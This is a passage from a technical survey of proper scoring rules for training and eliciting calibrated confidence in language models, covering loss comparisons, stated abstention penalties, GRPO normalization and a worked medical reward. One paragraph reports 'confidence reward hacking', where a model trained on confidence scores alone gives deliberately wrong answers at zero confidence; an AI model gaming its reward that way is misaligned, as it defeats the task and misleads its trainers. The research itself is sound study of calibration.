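Wrong training labels can cause a different problem, underconfidence. In another of Sarkar's experiments, 40% of the training digits had their labels replaced at random, while the test labels stayed correct. The network trained with cross-entropy recognised 91.5% of the test digits but had an ECE of 0.391. Most of that error must have been underconfidence, since at that accuracy overconfidence could account for at most 0.085 of it. Only about 60% of the training labels were correct, so a proper loss rewarded the network for reporting about 60% confidence. A network trained with a proper loss based on squared errors had the same problem,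 with an ECE of 0.350.

The linear loss, which is improper, had an ECE of only 0.028 and an accuracy of 92.6%. It rewards exaggeration, which here cancelled the effect of the wrong labels, much as it offset people's conservatism in Phillips and Edwards' experiments.

When only a few labels are wrong, the gradients matter again, because a mislabelled example looks just like a confident mistake. The logarithmic loss pushes the model hard to fit that example, while the quadratic loss pulls the model only weakly towards it. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) add the two losses together so that the logarithmic loss corrects confident mistakes and the quadratic loss stops a few mislabelled examples from dominating.

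The sum only partly achieves this. For a mislabelled example that the model rates at 0.99, the gradient rises slightly, from 0.99 to 1.01. But the quadratic term also strengthens the gradients from moderate errors, which reduces the mislabelled example's relative influence. Whatever the loss, a single example isn't enough to determine whether the model or the label is wrong.

### The same confidence classifier, trained twice

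Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison for language models in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They collected answers from a 7-billion-parameter language model that they had trained to answer questions, along with whether each answer was correct. They then trained two copies of a second model of the same size to estimate the chance that an answer was right, one with cross-entropy and the other with Brier loss. They did this once for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and once for mathematics problems.

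| Training questions | Test questions | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, Brier | Squared error, cross-entropy | Squared error, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The two losses gave almost the same results on familiar kinds of question, which is roughly what the theory predicts for a flexible model with plenty of data. Damani and colleagues had removed some of the relevant paragraphs from HotpotQA so that the model would often be unsure. The gaps were much larger on unfamiliar questions, but cross-entropy did better after training on HotpotQA and Brier loss did better after training on mathematics. After training on HotpotQA, the classifier trained to minimise squared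 error even had higher squared error on new datasets than the one trained with cross-entropy.

Properness doesn't constrain the probabilities a model gives on questions unlike those in its training data. Two classifiers can agree on everything that training tested and still generalize differently. These results don't favour either loss, because there was only one pair of classifiers per training set and the result reversed between the two sets. But they show that the choice of loss can considerably change a model's stated confidence on unfamiliar questions.

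Both classifiers output a probability as a number, but a language model can also write its confidence in words or digits, which is called verbalized confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains verbalized confidence with a version of Brier loss. The model gives a probability to each number it might write, from 0 to 100% in equal steps, and the loss is the average squared error over those numbers, weighted by their probabilities. It is lowest when the model always writes the permitted number nearest the true chance of being right. Logarithmic loss would not work the same way, because the average would be infinite if the model had any chance of writing 100% for an answer that turned out to be wrong.

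## Stating the rule to a model compared with training on it

A researcher can describe a scoring rule to a language model in a prompt without training it on the rule. This is the closest parallel to the experiments on people, because the model stays fixed and only the stated rule changes. The model receives no payment, though, so it is more like the subjects in Burkina Faso who saw large payments they knew were hypothetical.

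### A stated penalty for wrong answers

Most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model does best by always guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose telling the model in each question how much an error costs. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the tester chooses. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

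p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is above t, so the model should answer above the threshold and abstain below it. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and answering is equivalent to buying four contracts at a price of 0.75, which together gain 1 point or lose 3. The stated penalty offers bets at only one price, rather than across the whole range as a strictly proper rule does, so it reveals only whether the model's belief is above or below t. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier preprint by the same four researchers, lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. This appears to be a mistake, since that penalty makes answering worthwhile when p is above two thirds.

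The tester can create the same incentive without penalizing wrong answers by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues used this wording in their main experiment, in which four leading models of the time answered 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. They set the threshold t at 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

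Stating the rule also improved the models' scores. With a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a penalty of 1, the average scores were:

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

However, the models didn't abstain enough at the higher thresholds. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The average score is the share of questions answered times (accuracy on those questions − t)/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. The models were therefore right on less than 75% of the questions they answered at a penalty of 3, and less than 90% at a penalty of 9.

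People who see the payoffs of a scoring rule often give a safe report. These models made the opposite mistake and took bets they should have refused. They may have believed their answers were more reliable than they were, or they may have had reasonable beliefs and applied the threshold badly. We can't tell which from abstention rates alone, just as we can't tell from a report alone whether a human forecaster is hedging.

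When the prompt said that only correct answers would receive credit, GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, showed the clearest response. Its share of non-answers fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, while its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so the model had been withholding mostly bad guesses. It could identify doubtful answers, but one sentence about scoring was enough to make it give them.

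### Payoffs, advice and attitudes to risk

The prompt may have worked because it stated what to do, not because the model worked out what the payoffs implied. One of Kalai and colleagues' sample instructions gives the points for right and wrong answers, then adds that the model should therefore abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Danz and colleagues separated advice from payoffs in their experiments on people. A comparable test for models would state the points but not the threshold.

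Comparing the two wordings of the rule could also help detect loss aversion. Suppose an agent measures losses from zero and weighs them 2.4 times as heavily as equal gains. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer costs 1 point, the agent will answer only when it is more than about 71% sure. If abstaining instead earns half a point and no answer scores below zero, it will answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. An agent that cares only about the expected score uses a 50% threshold under both wordings. Kalai and colleagues report that a small check with the penalty wording suggested similar performance, which gives no sign of strong loss aversion. But they did not set out to measure attitudes to risk, and similar scores could hide some difference in how often the models abstained.

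### Showing a model its past scores

A person can also learn about a rule by seeing how past reports scored. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives language models this experience without any training. The model first answers 50 four-option multiple-choice questions and states its confidence in each answer. After each question, it sees whether it was right and how many points it scored. The researchers then put the record of the whole game before each new test question and ask the model to think step by step.

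The scores follow a version of the logarithmic rule that gives zero points at 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly at random. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187.

Across four models and three sets of test questions, the full method reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.311 to 0.130. Much of the improvement came from the instruction to think step by step, which gave an ECE of 0.166 without the game. The game alone gave 0.279.

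Fang and colleagues then replaced the logarithmic scores with "symmetric linear" ones. With r as the stated confidence, a right answer earned r − 1/4 and a wrong answer lost the same amount. They describe this rule as strictly proper, but it isn't. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score is

(2p − 1)(r − 1/4),

which is a straight line in r, so this rule rewards exaggeration just as the ordinary linear rule does. A model with a 70% chance of being right would expect 0.18 points for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 99%.

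The change of rule made little difference. Fang and colleagues ran the logarithmic and linear versions on two models, each with two sets of questions and five random samples. They report an average advantage for the logarithmic rule of 0.011 in ECE and 0.007 in squared error. The results in their table give slightly larger gaps, about 0.012 and 0.009. On the hardest combination, an 8-billion-parameter model answering academic questions, the ECE was 0.329 with the logarithmic scores and 0.356 with the linear ones.

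One of these rules rewards exaggeration and so isn't proper. The result therefore suggests that the models weren't trying to maximise their points, not that two proper rules produce the same reports. The models had little reason to study the scores, because the record also contained their running accuracy, their average confidence and remarks such as "You are currently overconfident". Each model was told that the scores measured calibration and asked to adjust its confidence, but it was never given the formula. It could follow that request equally well under either rule.

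None of these experiments described the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical rules to the same fixed model. People tested under several rules may carry habits from one to the next, but a researcher can ask the same model the same question under each rule in separate conversations, so that none affects another. The prompts would need to state the payoffs without saying that honesty is best, and to vary the steepness of the payoffs as well as their shape.

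### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

If a fixed model responds only partly to a stated threshold, training might teach it to respond fully. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, using a 4-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. For each training problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated t and the penalty in the prompt, and rewarded the model by the stated rule.

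In this preliminary run, the trained model hardly responded to t, abstaining about as often when the prompt set no penalty for errors as when it set a large one. It also refused too many questions at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and was often less accurate than a model that Wu and colleagues had trained only to answer correctly. They concluded that varying the threshold made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

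*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the failure and traced it to the training algorithm, GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and makes the responses with positive results more likely.

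Suppose six of eight responses are right and two are wrong. The wrong ones receive −1 at t = 0.5 and −9 at t = 0.9. After subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO gives each right response 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. The same thing happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome, such as wrong answers and abstentions. The value of t matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't solve the problem.

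He and colleagues first stopped dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, the results are then 0.5 and −1.5 at t = 0.5, and 2.5 and −7.5 at t = 0.9. But the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so questions with high thresholds can dominate training. They therefore multiplied every reward at threshold t by (1 − t)^b. This changes the steepness but not the best decision, which is still to answer only when p is above t.

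The value of b would not affect an ideal agent's behavior, but it did affect the trained model's. With b = 0, the model learned to distinguish between thresholds early, though its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b = 1, which keeps the penalty below 1, it barely distinguished between thresholds. He and colleagues got the best balance by raising b gradually from 0 to 1 during training.

The resulting 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the prompt. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its average abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the requested 90%. Mohamadi and colleagues had argued that one model lacks the capacity to handle every error penalty, so they trained a separate model for each. The result from He and colleagues is good evidence against that view, although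 they made only one training run per setting.

The model did much worse on obscure facts. On a verified version of SimpleQA, where it could answer only about 5% of questions correctly, its accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 0.381 across ten thresholds, compared with 0.389 for a model that He and colleagues trained only to answer correctly. Training had taught the model to meet the threshold on many questions, but not to identify most of the questions it would get wrong.

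The prompt used by He and colleagues stated only the required confidence and did not mention points or penalties. The training therefore taught the model to follow an instruction about confidence, and the result doesn't show that the model could derive the right threshold from an unfamiliar table of payoffs. The model trained only for correct answers was given the same instruction and barely changed its behaviour. The much larger models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to a stated rule without special training, so the effect of a prompt may depend heavily on the model.

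### Averaging over the thresholds

Wu and colleagues dealt with the failure by having the model write a confidence r after its answer, instead of telling it the threshold t. They treated the answer as an abstention whenever r was below t, so they could calculate the average reward over all thresholds and train the model on that average. This is the earlier construction of a proper rule from a collection of bets, with the distribution of thresholds as the weight function.

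To keep the rewards within limits, they rescaled them to 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If t is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward is

2r − r² if the answer is right, and −r² if it is wrong.

This is the quadratic rule minus one point for a wrong answer. Damani and colleagues used the same formula to reward both correct answers and honest confidence.

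Wu and colleagues also tried a spread proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which concentrates on thresholds near 0 and 1 and produces a logarithmic rule. Because this spread has an infinite total, they cut it off at a small distance ε from each end and scored more extreme reports as if they were at the cut-off. Like other cut-off versions of the logarithmic rule, it is not strictly proper near the ends.

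With ε = 0.01, for example, the two rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Quadratic: right | Quadratic: wrong | Logarithmic: right | Logarithmic: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.98 | −0.50 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.98 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

On this scale, the logarithmic reward penalizes a wrong answer at 90% confidence less than the quadratic reward does, although Wu and colleagues describe it as penalizing overconfidence more strongly. Its weight exceeds the quadratic weight only for reports above about 0.88 or below about 0.12. Fitting the logarithmic rule between fixed limits weakens it for reports in the middle of the range, as also happens when an experimenter pays people in chances of winning a prize.

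The safe report under both rewards is at or near 0, so a loss-averse model would understate its confidence everywhere instead of moving its reports to 50%.

### How the two rewards compared

Wu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with each reward and tested it on competition mathematics. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't sort answers into groups. They also measured how often the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 if its confidence were unrelated to correctness.

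A third measure, called SNR gain, compares the ratio of right to wrong answers across all thresholds with the ratio when the model answers everything. When the thresholds are evenly spread, SNR gain is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's average confidence in right answers to its average confidence in wrong ones. The last column gives the ratio itself.

| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | Right ranked above wrong | Confidence ratio |
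|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | Correctness only | 0.361 | 0.560 | 0.786 | 1.1 |
| BeyondAIME | Quadratic | 0.395 | 0.177 | 0.902 | 2.2 |
| BeyondAIME | Logarithmic | 0.364 | 0.174 | 0.854 | 3.0 |
| AIME 2024 | Correctness only | 0.705 | 0.223 | 0.877 | 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | Quadratic | 0.755 | 0.032 | 0.955 | 3.2 |
| AIME 2024 | Logarithmic | 0.701 | 0.075 | 0.894 | 3.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Correctness only | 0.608 | 0.301 | 0.886 | 1.2 |
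| AIME 2025 | Quadratic | 0.621 | 0.077 | 0.951 | 3.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Logarithmic | 0.638 | 0.084 | 0.900 | 3.9 |

Both rewards greatly improved calibration without obviously reducing accuracy. The differences between the two were much smaller. The quadratic reward made confidence rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably on all three tests, while the logarithmic reward always produced a larger ratio of average confidence in right answers to average confidence in wrong ones. This may be because the logarithmic rule rewards a model more for lowering its confidence in an almost certainly wrong answer from 10% to 1%, which raises the ratio considerably. The ratio is a poor measure of calibration because halving every stated confidence would leave it unchanged.

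On BeyondAIME, the model trained with the quadratic reward even had a lower average logarithmic loss (0.527) than the model trained with the logarithmic reward (0.722). We can't attribute this to the shape of the rule, because Wu and colleagues also changed the training algorithm. They used GRPO for the logarithmic reward, where they found it more stable, and PPO for the quadratic one. BeyondAIME has only 100 problems, so the difference in accuracy amounts to about three problems.

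PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward by minimising squared error. Wu and colleagues used the critic's prediction as a confidence score and obtained a smoothed ECE of 0.061 on BeyondAIME, far better than either kind of stated confidence. But on SimpleQA, which is unlike the mathematics used in training, the critic's error was 0.665, while the confidence stated by the model trained with the quadratic reward had an error of 0.459. How a model expresses its confidence can matter more than the choice between two proper rewards.

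He and colleagues' work allows a comparison between training a model to follow a stated threshold and training it on a reward averaged over thresholds. They scored models at ten thresholds, and at each threshold t a right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. With 4 billion parameters, the model trained on the averaged quadratic reward scored 0.235 and the model trained to follow a stated threshold scored 0.214. With 30 billion parameters, the stated-threshold model did better, scoring 0.261 compared with 0.236. The models trained on the averaged reward wrote their confidence only in tenths, so they could not distinguish a threshold of 0.81 from one of 0.89, a limit that did not apply to the models given the threshold in the prompt.

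### When training removes the rule's shape

A researcher can also reward confidence separately from the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) describes a logarithmic reward for the confidence that a model states in an answer it has already given. The answer is fixed by then, so the model can't raise its reward by changing it. By the usual proof for the logarithmic rule, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its confidence honestly.

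That proof covers the reward, but the training algorithm may change the reward before the model learns from it. This is most dangerous when the model forecasts a future event, because every forecast in a group is then scored against the same outcome. Suppose the true chance is 0.9 and GRPO compares a forecast of 0.9 with one of 0.99. Under the quadratic rule, the higher forecast scores 0.01 more if the event happens and 0.17 less if it doesn't. The higher forecast scores worse on average because the rare loss is much larger than the usual gain.

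If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, both differences become the same size. The higher forecast receives 1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.8. Training pushes the model towards certainty, just as the linear rule would. Switching to the logarithmic or spherical rule wouldn't help with this pair, because all three rules rank the two forecasts the same way once the outcome is known.

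He and colleagues cite two studies that point to this problem. Turtel and colleagues removed the division when training language models to predict future events, so that large errors would keep their effect. Bereket and Leskovec found that removing it reduced overconfidence. Comparisons of proper rewards that keep the division may therefore show little difference between them, because the algorithm has removed most of what distinguishes one rule from another.

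## Choosing a rule when honest uncertainty is the aim

Every strictly proper rule rewards honesty, so choosing between them requires another criterion. Some researchers recommend the logarithmic rule, some the quadratic rule, and some a rule designed for the particular use. Others think people need simple instructions more than a detailed payment formula.

### The case for the logarithmic rule

Bickel prefers the logarithmic rule for two reasons. On the common scale, a risk-averse forecaster usually hedges least under it. And when there are more than two possible outcomes, the logarithmic score still depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, while the quadratic and spherical scores also depend on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability.

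The quadratic rule can give a lower score to the student who put more probability on the right answer. For example, on an exam question with four options, one student gives the right option 60% and a single wrong option 40%, while another gives the right option 55% and each wrong option 15%. If the rule is scaled so that equal probabilities score 0 and full confidence in the right option scores 1, the first student scores 0.57 and the second 0.64. On one question in the Stanford exams that Bickel rescored, 28% of the class would have been involved in a reversal like this under the quadratic rule, and 31% under the spherical rule.

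Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved in 1966 that the logarithmic rule is essentially the only proper rule that depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, assuming that the score is a differentiable function of that probability. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that the assumption is unnecessary. Logarithmic scores also measure evidence. The difference between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the factor by which the outcomes should change our relative trust in the two forecasters.

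The argument from a single probability doesn't apply to a yes/no event, such as whether a model's answer is right, because the probability of "yes" fixes the probability of "no". Even with four options, a teacher could defend the lower score for the first student, who came close to betting on a particular wrong answer. Bickel notes that none of the three rules is proper for students who care about rank instead of score. The advantage in hedging exists on the common scale but can disappear on others.

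### The case for the quadratic rule

Selten's *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998) proves that the quadratic rule is the only one, up to scale, with four properties desirable for comparing theories that predict experimental results. One of them is symmetry, which requires the penalty for predicting p when the true probability is r to equal the penalty for predicting r when the true probability is p. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99, the quadratic penalty is 0.032 in both cases on the common scale. The logarithmic penalty is 0.208 for predicting 0.99 when the true probability is 0.9, but only 0.103 for predicting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.99.

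Selten also objects to the logarithmic rule's sensitivity to tiny probabilities. Suppose two theories each predict 100 outcomes. The first assigns 90% to the actual outcome 99 times and 10% once. The second assigns 99% to the actual outcome 99 times and one in a million the last time. Under the quadratic rule, the second theory scores 96.0 and the first 92.8. Under the logarithmic rule, the second scores only 78.6 to the first's 81.6, because of that one outcome.

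Whether this is a defect depends on what the probabilities are for. Someone who used the second theory to decide how much insurance to buy would have been badly misled, and the logarithmic score reflects that. But someone asking which theory usually predicts better might reasonably ignore the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. Symmetry is attractive when nobody knows how the probabilities will be used, but for most users, errors in one direction are more harmful than errors in the other.

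### Fitting the rule to its use

Merkle and Steyvers recommend choosing from a family of rules with the weight function

w(t) = t^(α−1) (1 − t)^(β−1).

Setting α and β to 0 gives the logarithmic rule, and setting both to 1 gives the quadratic rule. Unequal values put more weight on one end of the scale. The user first chooses c = α/(α + β), the loss from a false alarm as a share of the combined loss from a false alarm and a miss. The sum α + β determines how tightly the weight is concentrated around c.

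The choice of scoring rule can change a study's conclusions. Merkle and Steyvers compared 624 people's forecasts of world events with the average forecast for the same questions. Under the quadratic rule, the average beat 519 of them, which looks like strong evidence for the wisdom of crowds. Under a rule with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, which heavily penalises low probabilities for events that happen, it beat only 333. When α and β were equal, the average always beat a little over 80% of people, so using only the three familiar rules would not have revealed this disagreement.

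The same freedom allows an evaluator to pick a rule after seeing who wins under it. Choosing the rule before collecting the forecasts prevents this. Another danger is that a strictly proper rule can hardly distinguish between reports far from c. Merkle and Steyvers call such rules "practically non-strict" and give the example of α = 30 and β = 90, under which constant reports of 0.5 and 0.85 would earn almost the same score.

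For people, a well-chosen weight function may matter less than clear instructions, since Danz and colleagues found that showing the payoffs made reports less honest. The best argument against relying on instructions alone is that people may not work hard at a difficult forecast without payment. An experimenter can pay by a proper rule, tell people that honesty is in their interest, and show the formula only to those who ask. When a model is being trained, an instruction can't replace the formula, because the reward itself changes the model.

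### The decisions behind a reward

These disagreements are easier to settle if we treat choosing a rule as several separate choices. The main one is where on the probability scale to penalize errors most. A user who gains G by acting on a right answer and loses L by acting on a wrong one should act when the probability of being right is above the threshold L/(G + L). The rule should therefore penalize errors most near the thresholds of the people who will use the reports. If nobody knows those thresholds, the quadratic rule is a sensible default because it weights errors evenly across the scale.

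The designer must also decide whether to limit the penalty. The quadratic and spherical rules already limit it. With the logarithmic rule, the usual solution is to clip the report, for example by scoring any report above 99% as 99%. Unlike capping only the penalty, clipping keeps 98% the best report for a model that believes 98%. But a model whose belief is above 99% earns the same score for any report from 99% to 100%, so the designer should also prevent the model from displaying numbers beyond the clipping limits.

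Steepness matters for people because larger payments can increase both effort and hedging. He and colleagues point out that, for a model, multiplying every reward by one constant leaves the relative influence of different questions unchanged. But the constant matters if training has a second objective, such as the penalty many training methods impose on a model for moving away from its original behaviour. A shallow reward may be too weak to overcome that penalty where the model's original confidence was wrong.

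If the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence, the reward must also give credit for correct answers. Otherwise the easiest way to get a perfect score is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and report 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026). When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the quadratic or logarithmic score alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

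The last choice is the grid of permitted reports. Suppose a model may write only 90% or 99%. It should switch to 99% when its belief passes 94.5%, the midpoint, under the quadratic rule, but 96.0% under the logarithmic rule. If users act only on answers marked 99%, the two rules lead to different decisions for every belief between 94.5% and 96.0%, even though the model reports as honestly as the grid allows.

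### A medical question-answering model

A model that answers medical questions might state a confidence r in each answer, and its users might act on the answer if r is at least 95% and otherwise ask a doctor. This threshold makes sense if acting on a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as acting on a right one does good.

Putting all the weight at 95% would show only which side of the threshold the model's belief was on, as with the stated penalties of Kalai and colleagues. Merkle and Steyvers' family includes smoother rules with c = 0.95, such as the one with α = 19 and β = 1. Scaled so that a right answer at full confidence earns 1, its rewards are 20r¹⁹ − 19r²⁰ for a right answer and −19r²⁰ for a wrong one. A model that reports 95% when its belief is 90% then loses 0.14 in expected reward, but one that reports 50% when its belief is 70% loses only 0.0008. The rule is therefore practically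 non-strict over most of the scale, and a doctor who takes over the question would probably want to know whether the model's confidence was 50% or 70%.

A compromise is to keep an even weight everywhere and add more near the threshold:

w(t) = 2 for t below 0.9, and w(t) = 18 for t from 0.9 to 1.

In terms of bets, half of the contracts now have prices in the top tenth of the scale, centred on 95%. This also allows for some users who act at 92% or 98%. As in the reward that Wu and colleagues derived, a right answer earns the integral of (1 − t)w(t) from 0 to r, and a wrong answer loses the integral of t·w(t) over the same range. The results are:

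| Confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| r up to 0.9 | 2r − r² | −r² |
| r above 0.9 | 9(2r − r²) − 7.92 | 6.48 − 9r² |

The constants make the two pairs of formulas meet at 0.9. Some values are:

| Confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.95 | 1.06 | −1.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.08 | −2.34 |
| 1 | 1.08 | −2.52 |

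Let p be the model's chance of being right if it tries its best. A deliberately wrong answer earns at most 0, at zero confidence. An honest attempt has an expected reward of p² for p up to 0.9, and 9p² − 14.4p + 6.48 above that. Both expressions are positive and rise with p, so an honest attempt always has a higher expected reward than a deliberately wrong answer, and improving the chance of being right always increases that reward.

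However, the incentive to try is weak on hard questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01. Adding a bonus of 0.5 for every right answer would raise this to 0.06. The bonus doesn't depend on the reported confidence r, so the model still does best by stating its true confidence.

This reward penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence for most beliefs below the threshold. For a belief of 90%, reporting 95% lowers the expected reward by 0.0225, nine times as much as reporting 85%. For a belief of 95%, reporting 90% and reporting 100% lower it by the same amount. A model that can't get every confidence right should therefore tend to err toward underconfidence, and users will sometimes ask a doctor about an answer they could have trusted.

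Tan and colleagues found a similar tendency in practice. They trained models on rewards whose weight increased, stayed constant or decreased as confidence rose. Models trained with decreasing weights were generally more overconfident. One model on one dataset was an exception, apparently because it often failed to follow the required format.

The weights already account for the 19-to-1 ratio of harm to benefit through the 95% threshold. A model that is 96% sure should therefore report 96%, and neither the model nor the designer should lower that number for extra safety.

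Whole percentages would be a reasonable grid. If the model could report only multiples of 10%, it would switch from 90% to 100% at a belief of 95%. Users would still act on the right answers, but they would see "100%" beside an answer with a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong.

Some systems ask a model for its confidence several times and combine the numbers. The best way to combine them also depends on the scoring rule. Neyman and Roughgarden show that each proper rule has a matching average, which guarantees the largest improvement in score over picking one of the reports at random. The quadratic rule matches the ordinary average, and the logarithmic rule matches the average of the log-odds. If three samples give 99%, 99% and 80%, the ordinary average is 92.7% and the log-odds average is 97.1%. The matching average for the medical reward gives 95.6%. If a designer chooses the reward carefully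 but combines the reports by habit, the choice of average may change which answers users act on.

### Comparing models trained under different rules

After choosing a rule, a designer can train a second model under a different rule and see what changes. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this with five proper rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, training a 120-billion-parameter model to forecast news events under each. They used the same 7,076 training questions and settings each time, then tested the resulting models on 965 new questions. To preserve the shape of each rule, they didn't divide the rewards by their standard deviation or penalise departures from the original model.

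In the table, Beta(8, 8) and Beta(2, 8) are members of Merkle and Steyvers' family. Beta(8, 8) has most of its weight near one half, and Beta(2, 8) has most of its weight on low probabilities. The last column gives the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't.

| Training reward | Squared error | ECE | Logarithmic score | Correct ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
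| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | −0.559 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | −0.513 | 0.741 |
| Quadratic | 0.165 | 0.057 | −0.519 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | −0.527 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | −0.522 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8, 8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | −0.554 | 0.737 |

Training under any of the three common rules improved the forecasts far more than switching between them did. The concentrated Beta(8, 8) rule left the model almost as badly calibrated as it was before training. That is a good reason to keep some weight across the whole scale in the medical example.

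These figures come from one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and quadratic runs with three random seeds each, the quadratic model's advantages disappeared. The two rules gave identical average ordering and nearly identical squared error. The average ECE was 0.043 for the logarithmic rule and 0.066 for the quadratic. This difference is about twice its standard error, which suggests that the logarithmic rule gives better calibration, but individual logarithmic runs ranged from 0.031 to 0.063. The textbook logarithmic rule is also 2.8 times as steep as the textbook quadratic rule on the common scale, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of shape.

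Using a statistical model of forecast errors, Turtel and colleagues estimated that the quadratic models used more of the relevant information, while the logarithmic models gave less noisy forecasts. This difference held up better across the seeds. Combining several samples can reduce noise but can't supply missing information. In the original runs, the median of five forecasts from the quadratic model beat the logarithmic model's median even on the logarithmic score (−0.503 versus −0.505). The better training rule may therefore depend on whether users see one sample or a combination.

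Scoring the same held-out reports under several rules takes much less compute than training a second model. If one model scores best under all of them, the choice of rule hardly matters for that comparison. If the best model depends on the rule, the designer should find the part of the scale where the models differ and check whether any user makes decisions there.

### Looking at the reports themselves

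A histogram of the reports can show problems that an average score does not. A cluster at 50% may mean that forecasters are playing safe or that they know nothing, and outcomes help to distinguish the two. If events reported at 50% happen half the time regardless of other evidence, the reports are probably honest. If the ones that were likely according to other evidence happen 70% of the time, forecasters did not use or did not report information that was available to them. If reports cluster at a limit, the designer can move it from 99% to 99.9%. If the cluster moves too, the old limit was preventing more extreme reports.

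The medical model's reports around 95% are worth checking separately, because the overall ECE could look good even if those reports were miscalibrated. This check takes a lot of data. With 475 answers reported at about 95%, the standard error of their accuracy is one percentage point, so a true accuracy of 94% would be hard to distinguish from 95%.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration replaces each report with the frequency at which similar reports were right. The designer fits a correction curve on one set of held-out answers and tests it on another. A common method multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, which preserves the order of the reports if the multiplier is positive.

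Recalibrating reports against outcomes can repair a consistent distortion. For example, multiplying the log-odds by the right constant exactly reverses the hedging of a forecaster with exponential utility under the logarithmic rule. If her beliefs were also too confident, however, recalibration will correct the hedging and the overconfidence together, producing a probability that matches the outcomes but may not be the one she believed.

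Recalibration can't separate cases that received the same report. Suppose a medical model reports 95% on drug questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and on an equal number of anatomy questions, where it is right 99% of the time. Recalibration changes both reports to 94.5%, and users stop acting on all of these answers, including the anatomy answers they could have safely acted on. A separate curve for each subject would help, but only if the designer knows which division matters and has enough data for each subject. Recalibration also can't recover beliefs that a forecaster hid by reporting 50%, or make up for research she skipped because the incentive was weak.

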